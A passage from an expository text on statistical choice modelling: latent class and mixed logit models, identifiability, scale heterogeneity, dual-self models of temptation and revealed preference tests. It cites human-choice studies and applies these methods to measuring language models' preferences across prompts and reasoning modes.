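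An earlier study fitted four classes to Irish voters' rankings of five candidates and interpreted them as voting blocs. Zhao and colleagues point out that four classes with five options fall in the non-identifiable range, and that the generic identifiability result requires at least six options. A quite different set of blocs might therefore fit the same votes equally well.

Most experiments on language models don't collect rankings. Zhao and Xia showed that two classes are also identifiable from single choices, if the menus include sets of two, three and four options. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) settled the case of pairs alone in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*. They proved that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models with unknown weights is generically identifiable from pair probabilities if there are at least five options. Their result doesn't require any two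 answers to come from the same class, so it applies even if utilities are redrawn at every choice.

Two classes need at least five options because four give too few pair probabilities. With four options, each class has three free utilities and there is one free weight, which makes seven unknowns but only six probabilities. With five options, there are nine unknowns and ten probabilities. By the same count, three classes need at least seven options. But having enough probabilities doesn't guarantee a unique solution. The theorem covers only two classes, and no such guarantee exists for larger mixtures like those of Chawla and colleagues, although 50 options supply plenty of pairs.

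Choices from pairs can identify two logit classes because the model assumes a particular shape for the noise. Without such an assumption, even choices from every menu can't always separate one mixture of orderings from another when there are four options. The logit formula ties together each class's choices on different pairs, and the algorithm finds the classes by searching for departures from that pattern. If the real errors follow some other formula, it may find classes that don't exist.

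### Why recoverable classes can still be unstable

Zhang and colleagues give an example of the exceptional cases. Suppose every option other than the parrot and tea always has a utility of 0. In one mixture, half of the draws give both the parrot and tea a utility of 2, and the other half give both −2. In a second mixture, half of the draws give the parrot 2 and tea −2, and the other half do the reverse. Every pair of options splits 50–50 under both mixtures, as it would for a completely indifferent chooser.

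Although these ambiguous mixtures have zero volume, the mixtures close to them have positive volume. The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the pair probabilities exactly, and Zhang and colleagues set aside the problem of estimating them. In a finite sample from a mixture near an ambiguous one, the likelihood has a long, nearly flat ridge, and changing a few answers can move the best fit from one end of the ridge to the other.

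Overlap between classes has the same effect. Suppose two equally common classes choose a over b 86% and 69% of the time, which correspond to utility gaps of about 1.8 and 0.8. Together they choose a 77.7% of the time, while a single utility function with the average gap of 1.3 would choose it 78.9% of the time. That 1.2-point difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 4,800 answers to that one question, and a single utility function with a slightly smaller gap would match the 77.7% exactly. The second class could be detected only by comparing many pairs, because the gaps that fit each pair separately may be inconsistent with a single utility function.

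Joint data are far more informative. Suppose that each context contains 24 questions on which the same two classes differ by this much, and that a context keeps its class throughout. The number of answers that the first class favours would then have a variance of 8.0 between contexts, compared with 4.2 if all the answers were independent. About 40 contexts, or 960 answers, would usually be enough to detect this excess variance.

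An analyst can measure the instability by resampling whole contexts, refitting the mixture each time, and checking whether the same classes return. It also helps to simulate data from the fitted mixture and check whether the method recovers the known classes, since a method that fails there can't be trusted on real answers.

### Lottery choices split between two theories

*Expected utility theory and prospect theory* (Harrison and Rutström, 2008) is the best-known example of fitting a mixture over single choices to human data. Its model lets each theory account for part of the data, whereas economists had long treated the two as rivals and chosen whichever fit better.

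They gave 158 students 60 pairs of lotteries each, and paid out three of the chosen lotteries. For 63 students the prizes were gains of up to $15. Another 58 received $15 first and then faced equivalent losses, and 37 received $8 and faced a mixture of gains and losses. After dropping the 1.7% of answers that expressed indifference, they had 9,311 choices. Their log-likelihood is

$$\ln L = \sum_i \ln\left[\pi\, \ell_i^{EU} + (1-\pi)\, \ell_i^{PT}\right],$$

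where $\ell_i^{EU}$ and $\ell_i^{PT}$ are the probabilities that expected utility and prospect theory give to choice $i$. The sum over theories is inside the sum over choices, so nothing ties a student's 60 choices to the same theory.

The estimated share $\pi$ was 0.55 for expected utility (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.69) and 0.45 for prospect theory. These are the shares of choices attributed to each decision rule, so they don't imply that 55% of the students were expected-utility maximisers. Harrison and Rutström chose not to sort students into types because earlier experiments had found that the kind of task affects which theory fits. They also wanted to allow for a person who weighs two criteria within one decision.

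Fitted alone to all the choices, prospect theory gave a loss-aversion parameter of 1.38, where 1 means no special aversion to losses, and hardly any distortion of probabilities. In the mixture, the loss-aversion parameter rose to 5.78 and the distortion became clear. Harrison and Rutström take this as a sign that the single-theory fit had blended two kinds of behaviour. That is plausible, but a component fitted mainly to the choices it explains best will tend to have more extreme parameters anyway. The loss-aversion estimate also became less precise, with its standard error rising from 0.22 to 1.61.

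The case for two processes is weaker than the even split suggests. On a standard test for comparing models, prospect theory alone decisively beat expected utility alone (statistic −10.33), but the mixture's advantage over prospect theory alone was well within the range of chance (−0.56). Harrison and Rutström also discuss a 1974 objection by the economist Richard Quandt: a share between 0 and 1 may mean only that some unknown third rule produced the choices, and that a blend of two wrong models approximates it better than either alone. They answer that the share has a direct meaning if one accepts that two processes may be at work, but when someone fits such a mixture to a language model, whether there are two is still an open question.

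Harrison and Rutström also let the share depend on personal characteristics, much as a membership equation does. The odds of prospect theory were about five times as high for women as for men with otherwise similar characteristics. For some students, one theory's predicted share was so close to zero that its parameters took wild values, so the plots of each theory's parameters include only students whose predicted share for that theory was at least a quarter.

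Conte, Hey and Moffatt (2009), in *Mixture models of choice under risk*, instead took the product over each student's choices inside the sum over types. They used data from 53 students who had each made 500 lottery choices over five days, and assumed that every student followed either expected utility or rank-dependent utility throughout. Rank-dependent utility is a relative of prospect theory that also distorts probabilities. They estimated that about 20% of the population were expected-utility types and 80% were rank-dependent. The mixture's log-likelihood was −6,716, compared with −6,860 if everyone was rank-dependent. Given their choices, all but one of the students almost certainly belonged to a single type.

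The 500 choices contribute a lot to this clean split. If each choice favours the right type by only 0.02 in log-likelihood on average, 500 of them give odds of about 22,000 to 1 for that type, while a context with 24 answers gives odds of 1.6 to 1. A clean split also doesn't show that the types differ greatly. Conte and colleagues note that some of the rank-dependent students distorted probabilities so little that they were close to expected utility, and that the estimated shares of each type changed with the formulas assumed for utility and for the distortion.

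## Separate classes or continuous variation in preferences

Preferences can vary continuously rather than fall into types. If a language model's preference for parrots varies slightly from one context to the next, two or three latent classes will fit its choices better than a single utility function. An analyst may then report two or three utility functions that don't exist. The main alternative to latent classes is the mixed logit, in which utilities vary continuously.

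### The mixed logit and its simulation

A mixed logit replaces the sum over classes with an integral over a distribution of tastes. If $f(u)$ is the density of utilities across contexts, the probability of all the answers in context $c$ is

$$P_c = \int \left[\prod_t P(y_{ct} \mid u)\right] f(u)\,du.$$

The product is inside the integral, just as it is inside the sum in the likelihood for classes drawn once per context. The analyst usually assumes that $f$ is normal and estimates its means and standard deviations. *Semi-nonparametric Latent Class Choice Model with a Flexible Class Membership Component* (Sfeir, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that mixed logits can approximate any random utility model. This result holds only if $f$ can take any shape, so a mixed logit with normally distributed tastes can still fit badly.

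The integral rarely has a closed formula, so a program draws $R$ sets of utilities from $f$ and averages the results:

$$\hat P_c = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \prod_t P(y_{ct} \mid u^{(r)}).$$

It then adjusts the means and standard deviations to maximise the sum of $\ln \hat P_c$ over contexts. Suppose the utility gap between a parrot and a bicycle is normally distributed across contexts, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The probability that the model picks the parrot three times out of three is 27.3%, and an estimate from 300 draws is typically off by 1.8 percentage points. The logarithm of such a noisy estimate is also slightly too low on average, which disadvantages the mixed logit relative to latent classes, whose likelihood needs no simulation. The analyst should therefore keep adding draws until the log-likelihood stabilises.

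### How classes appear where there are none

In that example, two equally common classes that pick the parrot 81% and 19% of the time give exactly the same results as continuous variation when there are three answers per context: three parrots 27% of the time, two 23%, one 23% and none 27%. When a context contains $n$ answers to one question, the frequencies depend only on the first $n$ moments of the choice probability (its average, the average of its square, and so on). A mixture of $k$ classes can match the first $2k-1$ moments of any distribution. So however many contexts are collected, two classes can produce the same results as any continuous variation if there are three answers per context, and three classes can do so if there are five.

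Longer contexts do help, but slowly. The table gives the frequencies for ten answers per context, with the best-fitting two and three classes.

| Split of ten answers, either way | Continuous variation | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 23% | 10% | 20% |
| 9–1 | 20% | 26% | 25% |
| 8–2 | 18% | 30% | 17% |
| 7–3 | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| 6–4 | 15% | 10% | 16% |
| 5–5 | 8% | 3% | 9% |

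With 200 contexts, adding a third class raises the expected log-likelihood by about 26, and replacing the three classes with the true distribution raises it by only 2.6 more. The analyst would probably report one class that favours parrots (89%), another that favours bicycles, and a third that is indifferent. The analyst would need about 640 contexts for a 90% chance of rejecting the three classes at the 5% level. The mixed logit describes the same data with two parameters instead of five.

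### The comparison on New Zealand roads

Greene and Hensher fitted both models to their drivers' choices among roads. In their mixed logit, only the three travel-time coefficients varied between drivers. Each had a triangular distribution from zero to twice its mean, so no driver could prefer a longer trip.

| Model | Free parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Single logit | 7 | −4,095.2 |
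| Mixed logit | 7 | −3,594.6 |
| Three latent classes | 23 | −3,532.9 |

With the width of each distribution fixed in advance, the mixed logit gained 500 units of log-likelihood without any extra parameters. The classes gained another 62 units but used 16 more parameters. BIC's penalty for those parameters grows with the sample size, so it favours the classes if the sample size is the 274 drivers and the mixed logit if it is the 4,384 choices.

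But the models differed in more than whether preferences fell into types or varied continuously. The latent classes also differed widely in their tastes for cost, tailgating and kinds of road, whereas in the mixed logit every driver had the same tastes for these. A mixed logit that let more tastes vary might have done as well as the latent class model.

The two models also give different estimates of how drivers respond to travel time. On two-lane roads, the mixed logit estimates that drivers value an hour of travel time at NZ$7.36 on average, compared with about NZ$3.60 in the latent class model. If trips on those roads took 50% longer, the mixed logit predicts that their share would fall by 9.3 percentage points, and the latent class model predicts 3.0. Greene and Hensher reached no conclusion about which model is better. A decade later, *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in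 Consumer Choice Behavior* (2012) still found no consensus on a preferred approach.

### Simulated consumers with known tastes

Simulations avoid this problem because the true tastes are known. *Preference-based Segments from Mixed Logit, Latent Class, and Latent Class Mixed Logit* (Campos-Requena and Vásquez-Lavin, 2025) compares the two models and a hybrid that allows continuous variation within each class. The latent class model identified consumer segments best only when heterogeneity was low and there were two segments. When heterogeneity was considerable, estimates of each consumer's tastes gave better segments than the fitted classes.

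*Market segmentation under the choice modelling framework* (Campos Requena, 2021) describes an earlier version of the study, without the hybrid. Each of its four experiments used 300 simulated data sets, in which 500 consumers each chose ten times among three products with two attributes. Two experiments divided consumers into classes whose members had identical tastes, and the other two drew each consumer's tastes from a normal distribution. Campos Requena grouped consumers by whether they liked or disliked each attribute and measured how far each model's estimated group sizes were from the true ones.

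| True tastes | Mixed logit | Latent classes, using class shares | Latent classes, using individual estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 15.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Three classes | 19.2 | 1.7 | 8.7 |
| Normal, two like/dislike patterns | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Normal, four like/dislike patterns | 3.0 | 11.5 | 6.9 |

(Average errors in percentage points, for the number of classes that did best. An individual estimate averages the class tastes, weighted by the consumer's probability of belonging to each class.)

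The mixed logit's advantage in the third row is too small to mean much, but the fourth row clearly shows that latent classes need not correspond to real types. Campos Requena fitted models with two, three and four classes there, and the four-class model had the best BIC of the three (10,571.9), although the data contained no classes. Someone who fitted only latent class models would have reported four types of consumer. None of the four classes matched the 15% of consumers who disliked the first attribute and liked the second. The mixed logit had a better BIC (10,510.6), so fitting both kinds of model would have prevented the mistake. When the data did contain two classes, BIC correctly favoured the latent class model.

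The number of types found in real data can depend on the model. In the same thesis, 1,257 people chose among mussels that differed in shell appearance, meat colour and nutrition. Campos Requena grouped the people by the signs of their estimated tastes and got eight groups with the mixed logit but only one with the four-class model.

### Identical tastes with different amounts of noise

A further source of spurious classes is scale heterogeneity, in which choosers share the same tastes but some choose more randomly than others. In a logit model, a scale factor $\lambda$ multiplies all the utilities:

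$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ means less noise. The data determine only the product $\lambda u$, so a latent class model fits a noisy group and a less noisy group with the same $u$ as two utility functions. This can easily happen by accident with a language model if an analyst pools single-token answers collected at temperatures 1 and 0.5. Halving the temperature exactly doubles $\lambda$, so an option chosen 73% of the time at temperature 1 is chosen 88% of the time at 0.5, and two classes will fit the pooled data better than one.

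A scale-adjusted latent class model gives each context both a taste class $h$ and a scale class $s$:

$$L = \prod_c \sum_h \sum_s w_h v_s \prod_t P(y_{ct} \mid \lambda_s u^{(h)}),$$

where $v_s$ is the share of scale class $s$ and one $\lambda$ is fixed at 1. An extra scale class costs only two parameters, however many options there are.

Magidson (2018), in *An improved latent class (LC) paradigm to obtain meaningful segments*, applied this to a survey in which people repeatedly picked the most and least important of several principles for healthcare reform. Magidson's company makes software for such models.

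| Model | Free parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Three taste classes | 44 | −10,585.4 |
| Four taste classes | 59 | −10,392.8 |
| Three taste classes, each with three noise levels | 48 | −10,359.5 |

Adding four parameters for noise improved the fit more than adding 15 parameters for a fourth set of tastes. In the largest of the four ordinary classes, with 39% of respondents, the standard deviation of the utilities was only 0.35, compared with 1.09 to 1.37 in the others. This class's utilities correlate at 0.61 and 0.45 with those of two other classes, as would be expected if it contained the noisier members of both. The model's BIC improved when Magidson set all of this class's utilities to zero, as if its members chose at random.

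Adjusting for noise doesn't settle how many sets of tastes there are, though. Magidson's fit kept improving as he added taste classes to the scale-adjusted model, and he chose three because the gains were smaller after that. Differences in taste can also remain after the adjustment. In *Preference heterogeneity in health valuation* (2023), 983 Peruvians compared descriptions of health and lifespan. Even with two noise levels in the model, adding a third taste class, which took 37 parameters, raised the log-likelihood by 294. One class cared most about quality of life, another cared most about length of life, and the third was in between.

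### One language model in one setting

Reusens and colleagues rejected the mixed logit because they treated each language model under each prompt as a single chooser. Their experiment combined seven attributes, including price, view and access to the hotel's club, into 480 possible rooms and paired these at random into 240 dilemmas. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro each chose a room for a user in every dilemma. Willingness to pay for an attribute is its coefficient divided by the price coefficient (with the sign reversed and the units converted), so differences in noise cancel out. Comparing the raw coefficients would be misleading. Club access has a coefficient of 9.94 for Gemini and 3.72 for GPT-4o, but Gemini's price coefficient is so much larger that its willingness to pay for the club is lower.

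A single logit is a reasonable choice for any one of these fits, but mainly because of the study design. The AI system answered each dilemma once, in a separate context, so no two answers shared a draw of utilities. Separating varying tastes from noise would therefore have required an assumption about the shape of the distribution of utilities.

Across prompts, however, the utilities themselves seem to change. Simply swapping which room came first had these effects on willingness to pay, in Hong Kong dollars:

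| | Harbour view, original order | Harbour view, swapped | Club access, original order | Club access, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 511 | 193 | 1,874 | 1,529 |
| GPT-4o | 116 | 365 | 1,349 | 1,473 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 264 | 241 | 849 | 725 |

Some of this variation is estimation error. For example, GPT-4o's coefficient for the view was not significantly different from zero in the original order. But wording had larger effects, in a consistent direction. Shortening the description of the club roughly halved what all three models would pay for it. A longer, more flattering description of the view nearly doubled its value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. By contrast, when Reusens and colleagues ran the experiment ten times at temperature 0.7, the pooled estimates stayed close to those at temperature zero, so sampling noise can't account for all the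 variation.

The argument against the mixed logit applies only to one model under one fixed prompt. If an analyst cares about a few particular prompts, fitting separate utilities to each is enough. If the prompts stand for the many ways users might word a request, a mixed logit makes sense, with each prompt treated as a chooser whose utilities stay the same across all 240 dilemmas. The study's eight prompts (the original wording and three paraphrases, each in two orders) are too few for this. Even if the utilities under each prompt were known exactly, the estimated standard deviation of a taste would have an error of about 27% with eight prompts and about 10% with fifty.

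### Comparing the two forms

An analyst who finds two classes should also fit a continuous model of about the same size. The closest match is a mixed logit with one source of variation,

$$u_c = \mu + a\,\eta_c,$$

where $\mu$ and $a$ each contain one number per free utility and $\eta_c$ is a standard normal draw for context $c$. Two latent classes follow the same formula, except that $\eta_c$ can take only two values. With 50 options the continuous model has 98 parameters and the two classes have 99, so a clear difference in log-likelihood must come from the shape of the variation. A standard mixed logit with an independent standard deviation for each utility also has 98 parameters, but it is a weaker rival. It assumes that a liking for parrots says nothing about a liking for tea, whereas classes capture such correlations automatically.

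It also helps to simulate data from the fitted continuous model, with the same number of contexts and answers, and fit latent classes to them. If these artificial data produce as many classes as the real data, with similar gains in fit, the real classes aren't evidence of types. (A better fit from either model may not bring better forecasts, as Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Flexibility without foresight*, found for human choices.)

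If the analysis still supports separate classes, they may differ only in scale. The simplest check is to centre each class's utilities on zero and calculate the correlation between them. If it is close to 1, the analyst can refit the model with the second class's utilities constrained to be $\lambda$ times the first's, which replaces 49 parameters with one when there are 50 options. If the log-likelihood hardly falls, the classes share the same preferences and differ only in noise. A difference in scale could not explain Gemini's choices across prompts. When the user was on a business trip and had picked the more expensive room in three earlier examples, Gemini's price coefficient changed sign, and it favoured the more expensive of two otherwise identical rooms.

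## Models of two selves behind each choice

In latent class and mixed logit models, one utility function governs each choice, though a different one may govern the next. Economists who study self-control often assume instead that two sets of preferences act on every choice at once. Most choice data can't distinguish two sets of preferences from one, but mathematical results show fairly precisely which data can.

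### A patient self and an impulsive one

*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) describes a chooser made up of a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, each of which lives for one period and cares about nothing after it. All of them get the same enjoyment from what happens today. In each period, the long-run self can first alter the short-run self's preferences, though doing so lowers utility. The short-run self then takes whatever it now likes best.

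The long-run self can therefore foresee what each degree of restraint will lead to. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, under fairly weak conditions, playing this game amounts to maximising a single objective. Let $u_i$ be the immediate utility of option $i$ and $v_i$ the discounted value of everything it brings later. From a menu $D$, the pair picks the option with the highest value of

$$u_i + v_i - g\Big(\max_{j \in D} u_j - u_i\Big).$$

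The function $g$ is the cost of self-control. It depends on how much immediate utility the chooser passes up, and it is zero when the chooser picks the most tempting option.

Suppose a smaller reward is worth 10 now, and a larger one is worth nothing now and 16 later, after discounting. Taking the smaller reward requires no restraint and gives 10. Waiting gives $16 - g(10)$, where $g(10)$ is the utility lost through restraint when passing up 10, so the pair takes the smaller reward if $g(10) > 6$. If restraint reduces utility by as much as the amount passed up, waiting is worth only 6. But if both rewards come a year later, neither tempts today's short-run self, and the pair chooses the larger one.

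People do reverse their choices in this way. In an experiment that Fudenberg and Levine (2011) discuss in *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, 82% of participants preferred $175 now to $192 in four weeks. When the experimenters added 26 weeks to both delays, only 37% preferred the earlier payment.

A single agent can also produce a reversal. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) describes an agent whose discount factor changes at random from period to period, between 0.4 and 0.9 in the paper's example. Offered 50 now or 100 next period, the agent takes the 50 when the factor is 0.4 (because $40 < 50$) and waits when it is 0.9. If the two values are equally likely, the agent expects a factor of 0.65 for any later period, so it always plans to wait when both rewards are in the future. Its choices between 50 now and 100 next period would vary from one occasion to another, whereas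 those of two selves with a fixed control cost would vary only through noise.

### Why a constant price of restraint is invisible

If every unit of restraint costs the same amount $\gamma$, the objective becomes

$$(1+\gamma)\,u_i + v_i - \gamma \max_{j \in D} u_j.$$

The last term is the same for every option on the menu, so it can't affect the choice. The rest is an ordinary utility function with an extra term, $\gamma u_i$, that favours immediate rewards. Logit noise doesn't help reveal the second self, because the common term also cancels from the choice probabilities.

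Dividing by $1+\gamma$ gives $u_i + \beta v_i$ with $\beta = 1/(1+\gamma)$, which is the standard formula for present bias, known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting. When restraint lowers utility by as much as the utility passed up ($\gamma = 1$), the model is therefore equivalent to halving the value of all later rewards.

The missing term does matter if the chooser can pick its menu in advance. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the pair waits for the larger reward, because $16 - 5 = 11$ is more than 10. If it had removed the smaller reward beforehand, waiting would have been worth 16, so it would give up as much as 5 to remove an option it was not going to take. Someone who cares only about which reward they end up with would give up nothing for this, even if they were present-biased.

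### Rising costs and mental load

Fudenberg and Levine argue that the cost of self-control is convex, so each further unit of restraint has a higher cost than the last. If $g(x) = 0.1x^2$, the cost of passing up 10 now is still 10, so the pair takes the smaller reward, as it does with $\gamma = 1$. Now suppose each reward has a one-half probability of arriving. The linear cost of restraint is then 5, and the pair still takes the smaller reward because $5 + 5$ is more than 8. The convex cost is only 2.5, so the pair waits, because $5 + 2.5$ is less than 8.

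This pattern appeared in the experiment with payments of $175 and $192. When the payments had a 50% chance of arriving, 39% of participants chose the earlier one if it was immediate and 33% if it was 26 weeks away. Fudenberg and Levine note that a later study did not find this effect of uncertainty, although its sample was very small.

Convex costs can also make a choice depend on an option that the chooser rejects. Here are three desserts, with the same $g$:

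| | Immediate utility | Total utility | Less control cost, without ice cream | Less control cost, all three on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 0 | 20 | 17.5 | 10 |
| Frozen yogurt | 5 | 15 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Ice cream | 10 | 8 | – | 8 |

The chooser prefers broccoli to yogurt until ice cream is added to the menu, then picks yogurt as a compromise. With logit noise, yogurt's share rises from 8% to 91%. This violates regularity, so no mixture of preference orderings can produce it. However, convex control costs produce this effect only when the added option is more tempting than the others, so they don't explain why Buchanan and Foster could change language models' preferences between two portfolios by adding one that was worse than both.

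Mental load is another way to expose the second self. In an experiment by the marketing researchers Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, people memorised a two-digit or seven-digit number and then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. With the real desserts in front of them, 41% of those with the short number chose cake, compared with 63% of those with the long one. When they saw only photographs, the shares were 42% and 45%, and the difference was not significant.

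Fudenberg and Levine treat the load $d$ as drawing on the same limited resource as self-control, so the extra cost of resisting a temptation $x$ is $g(d+x) - g(d)$. The cost of resisting the yogurt is 2.5 without load and 6.5 with a load of 4, which makes the chooser switch from broccoli to yogurt. A linear cost can fit the cake experiment equally well if its rate rises with the load. The two versions make different predictions when a third dessert is added to the menu.

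### Estimating temptation from savings

The usual way to estimate such a model is to choose summary figures from the data, called moments, and find the parameters that bring the model's predictions closest to them. DellaVigna (2018), in *Structural Behavioral Economics*, recommends this minimum-distance approach because it is transparent. When the model has no simple formula for its predictions, the method of simulated moments calculates them from simulated people.

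Bucciol (2009), in *Measuring Self-Control Problems*, applied the method to American household savings. His utility function has the linear form, so temptation cannot be detected from a single spending decision. But saving is partly a choice of future menus, because money in an ordinary account can tempt the household next year, while a retirement account puts some of it out of reach. In his model, households can withdraw at most half of their retirement savings before they retire.

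He used the Survey of Consumer Finances from 1995 to 2004, with 1,763 households aged 41 to 45 and 1,455 aged 61 to 65. The four moments were the average ratio of ordinary financial wealth to income and the average ratio of retirement wealth to income in each age group. He fixed quantities such as investment returns and survival rates from other sources, then simulated 2,000 lives for each trial set of parameters. He then compared the best fits with and without temptation.

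| | No temptation | With temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.931 | 0.996 |
| Risk aversion | 1.68 | 0.90 |
| Relative temptation | 0 (fixed) | 0.160 |
| Distance from the data | 0.595 | 0.187 |
| Simulated retirement wealth, ages 61 to 65 | 93% too high | 24% too high |

A relative temptation of 0.160 corresponds to $\gamma = 0.160/0.840 \approx 0.19$, so resisting reduces utility by about a fifth of the utility passed up. The estimate is many standard errors from zero. Adding temptation to the model reduced its distance from the data by more than two thirds, but a test of whether the remaining distance could be due to chance rejected both models.

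The estimate also depends heavily on what Bucciol assumed about retirement accounts. Relative temptation falls to 0.083 if households can withdraw only a quarter of the money early, and rises to 0.306 if they can withdraw three quarters. His model leaves out other reasons for holding these accounts, some of them powerful. DellaVigna describes a company where participation in the retirement plan rose from about 45% to 90% after it began enrolling employees by default. A model with one self and a realistic treatment of defaults might fit the savings data as well as Bucciol's model with temptation.

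### Two criteria in a game show

In *Dual Criteria Decisions*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2012) gave the two parts of a chooser separate likelihoods. They studied 2,317 decisions by 461 contestants on the British version of *Deal or No Deal*. Each contestant has one of 22 boxes, which hold prizes from 1p to £250,000. After each round of opening other boxes, the contestant can accept a cash offer or play on. Offers start at about 15% of the average remaining prize and rise to about 73%, so a contestant who plays on can expect better offers.

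One criterion is the utility of the possible prizes, with extra weight on the best and worst outcomes. The other is only the probability that the contestant wins a satisfying amount. As in Harrison and Rutström's mixture of two theories, the probability of each decision is a weighted average of its probabilities under the two criteria.

The estimated weight was 0.35 on the first criterion (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.40) and 0.65 on the second. By these estimates, a prize becomes more satisfying than not at around £44,000.

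Andersen and colleagues interpret the weights as two processes at work within one person's decision. The likelihood would be the same if the contestant used only one criterion for each choice and switched between the two at random.

Andersen and colleagues also discuss combining the criteria into one score, with weights $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, which would make the contestant a single chooser again. The two forms can give very different predictions. Suppose the satisfying-amount criterion gives log-odds of −2 for accepting an offer, while the other gives +20. With weights of 0.65 and 0.35, the single score is 5.7, so the contestant almost certainly accepts. In the mixture, the probability of accepting is only about 43%, and increasing the +20 further would barely raise it. Andersen and colleagues chose the mixture because they considered it the more natural reading of the psychological theory,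 so their weights don't show that it predicts better than a single score.

### Shifting the balance

As with a couple's separate utilities, two selves can be detected from choices only when the balance between them changes while the options stay the same. Mental load changes the balance directly. If self-control has convex costs, changing the menu or the probability of payment can also shift the balance, but a rival explanation, such as confusion over a longer menu, may fit those data equally well.

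Even a successful manipulation needs more than two settings. If an analyst fits one utility function without load and another with it, any difference between them is compatible with two selves, and equally with two unrelated utilities. A third, intermediate load makes the theory testable. If load changes only the balance between the same two selves and the amount of noise, the third utility function must be a weighted combination of the first two:

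$$U_3 = a\,U_1 + b\,U_2.$$

With 50 options, three unrelated logit utilities have 147 free parameters, while the two-self model has 100. If the two-self model fits nearly as well, two fixed sets of preferences with a shifting balance are a good summary of the choices. If it fits much worse, the manipulation has done something other than shift that balance.

### Reasoning before the answer

For a language model, the obvious counterpart to mental load is whether it may reason in writing before it answers. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models on choices between two gambles, presented in different orders and framed as gains or losses. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, mostly chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff, whatever the order or framing. Order and framing strongly affected the choices of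 conversational models. Among the leading commercial models and DeepSeek's, the correlation with a perfect payoff maximiser's choices was 0.86 to 1 for reasoning models and less than 0.5 for conversational ones.

The two groups consist of different trained models, each of which could have a single utility function, so the difference between the groups does not show that any one model has both a deliberate and an impulsive self. The same is true of the study's closest pairs, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its mathematical variant, because further training changed the weights. Ge and colleagues conclude from such pairs that training for mathematical reasoning explains the difference between the groups.

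They also varied whether they asked each model for no explanation, one sentence or a short mathematical justification. Choices were typically closest to payoff maximisation with the one-sentence explanation, which fits poorly with the idea that more deliberation steadily strengthens a patient self. However, an explanation given after the choice can affect it only through the wording of the request, so this is a weaker manipulation than asking the model to reason first.

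A few studies have switched reasoning on and off within the same model. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked models to choose between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. Qwen3-8B required a larger premium for a longer delay in both modes, but the size of the premium differed between modes. Most of the other models did not respond to delay as discounting requires, even with reasoning on, so estimating their patience would make little sense.

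Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B a standard questionnaire about delayed payments. The answers give a discount rate $k$, where a payment $r$ after $t$ days is worth $r/(1+kt)$ today. When the models answered directly, the rate was 0.0025 for the smaller model and 0.0016 for the larger one, so $100 in 100 days was worth $80 to the smaller model and $86 to the larger one. It is worth $43 to typical people, whose rate is about 0.013. Reasoning made the smaller model less patient and the larger one more patient. If reasoning simply strengthened a long-run self, both should have become more patient. The result for the smaller model is less certain, since *Sparks of Rationality* found that Qwen3-4B's choices often had only a weak or irregular relation to delay.

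Reasoning may also change whose preferences a model imitates. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a transcript in which a model, asked to explain its answers about delayed rewards, replied that it had simulated how people typically choose. Such explanations are unreliable, but this one could be true. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the persona of a heroin user, its discount rate rose from 0.0025 to 0.0041, even though the payments on offer stayed the same.

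An analyst who forbids reasoning also has to check that the model has stopped reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that even with its thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. The problem was smaller for multiple-choice questions and smallest for yes/no questions, which is encouraging for preference experiments. With an open model, the analyst can avoid the problem by reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" before the model writes anything.

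Reasoning can improve arithmetic as well. A model that always favours the higher expected payoff, but often miscalculates it when answering immediately, would look as if a more rational self took over once it could reason. Stating each gamble's expected payoff in the prompt would separate the two explanations. If the effect of reasoning then disappears, one utility function with calculation errors is enough to explain the choices. If the effect remains, the analyst can cap the reasoning at several lengths and test whether the utilities fitted at intermediate lengths are combinations of those at the two extremes.

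## Tests for several decision makers who bargain

Economists have looked for two decision makers mainly in the purchases of households run by couples. Their tests use choices made within a budget instead of choices between pairs of options, and many don't assume a formula for the utilities. Economists first check whether a single utility function could explain everything the household bought.

### The test for one chooser

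Suppose a household spends $10 a week on tea and coffee. In the first week, tea costs $1 a packet and coffee $2, and the household buys 2 packets of tea and 4 of coffee. In the second week the prices are swapped, and it buys 4 packets of tea and 2 of coffee. In each week, the household could have bought the other week's bundle for $8 and had $2 left over. If more is better, a utility function that explained both choices would have to rank each bundle above the other, which is impossible.

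The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to any number of purchases. Write $p_t \cdot x_s$ for the cost of bundle $x_s$ at the prices of week $t$. A bundle $x_t$ is directly revealed preferred to $x_s$ if the household bought $x_t$ when $x_s$ cost no more, so that $p_t \cdot x_t \ge p_t \cdot x_s$. These comparisons can form chains. The axiom requires that if a chain leads from $x_t$ to $x_s$, then

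$$p_s \cdot x_s \le p_s \cdot x_t.$$

In other words, the household never paid more for $x_s$ than $x_t$ would have cost that week. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sets out the economist Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem that choices satisfy the axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains them all.

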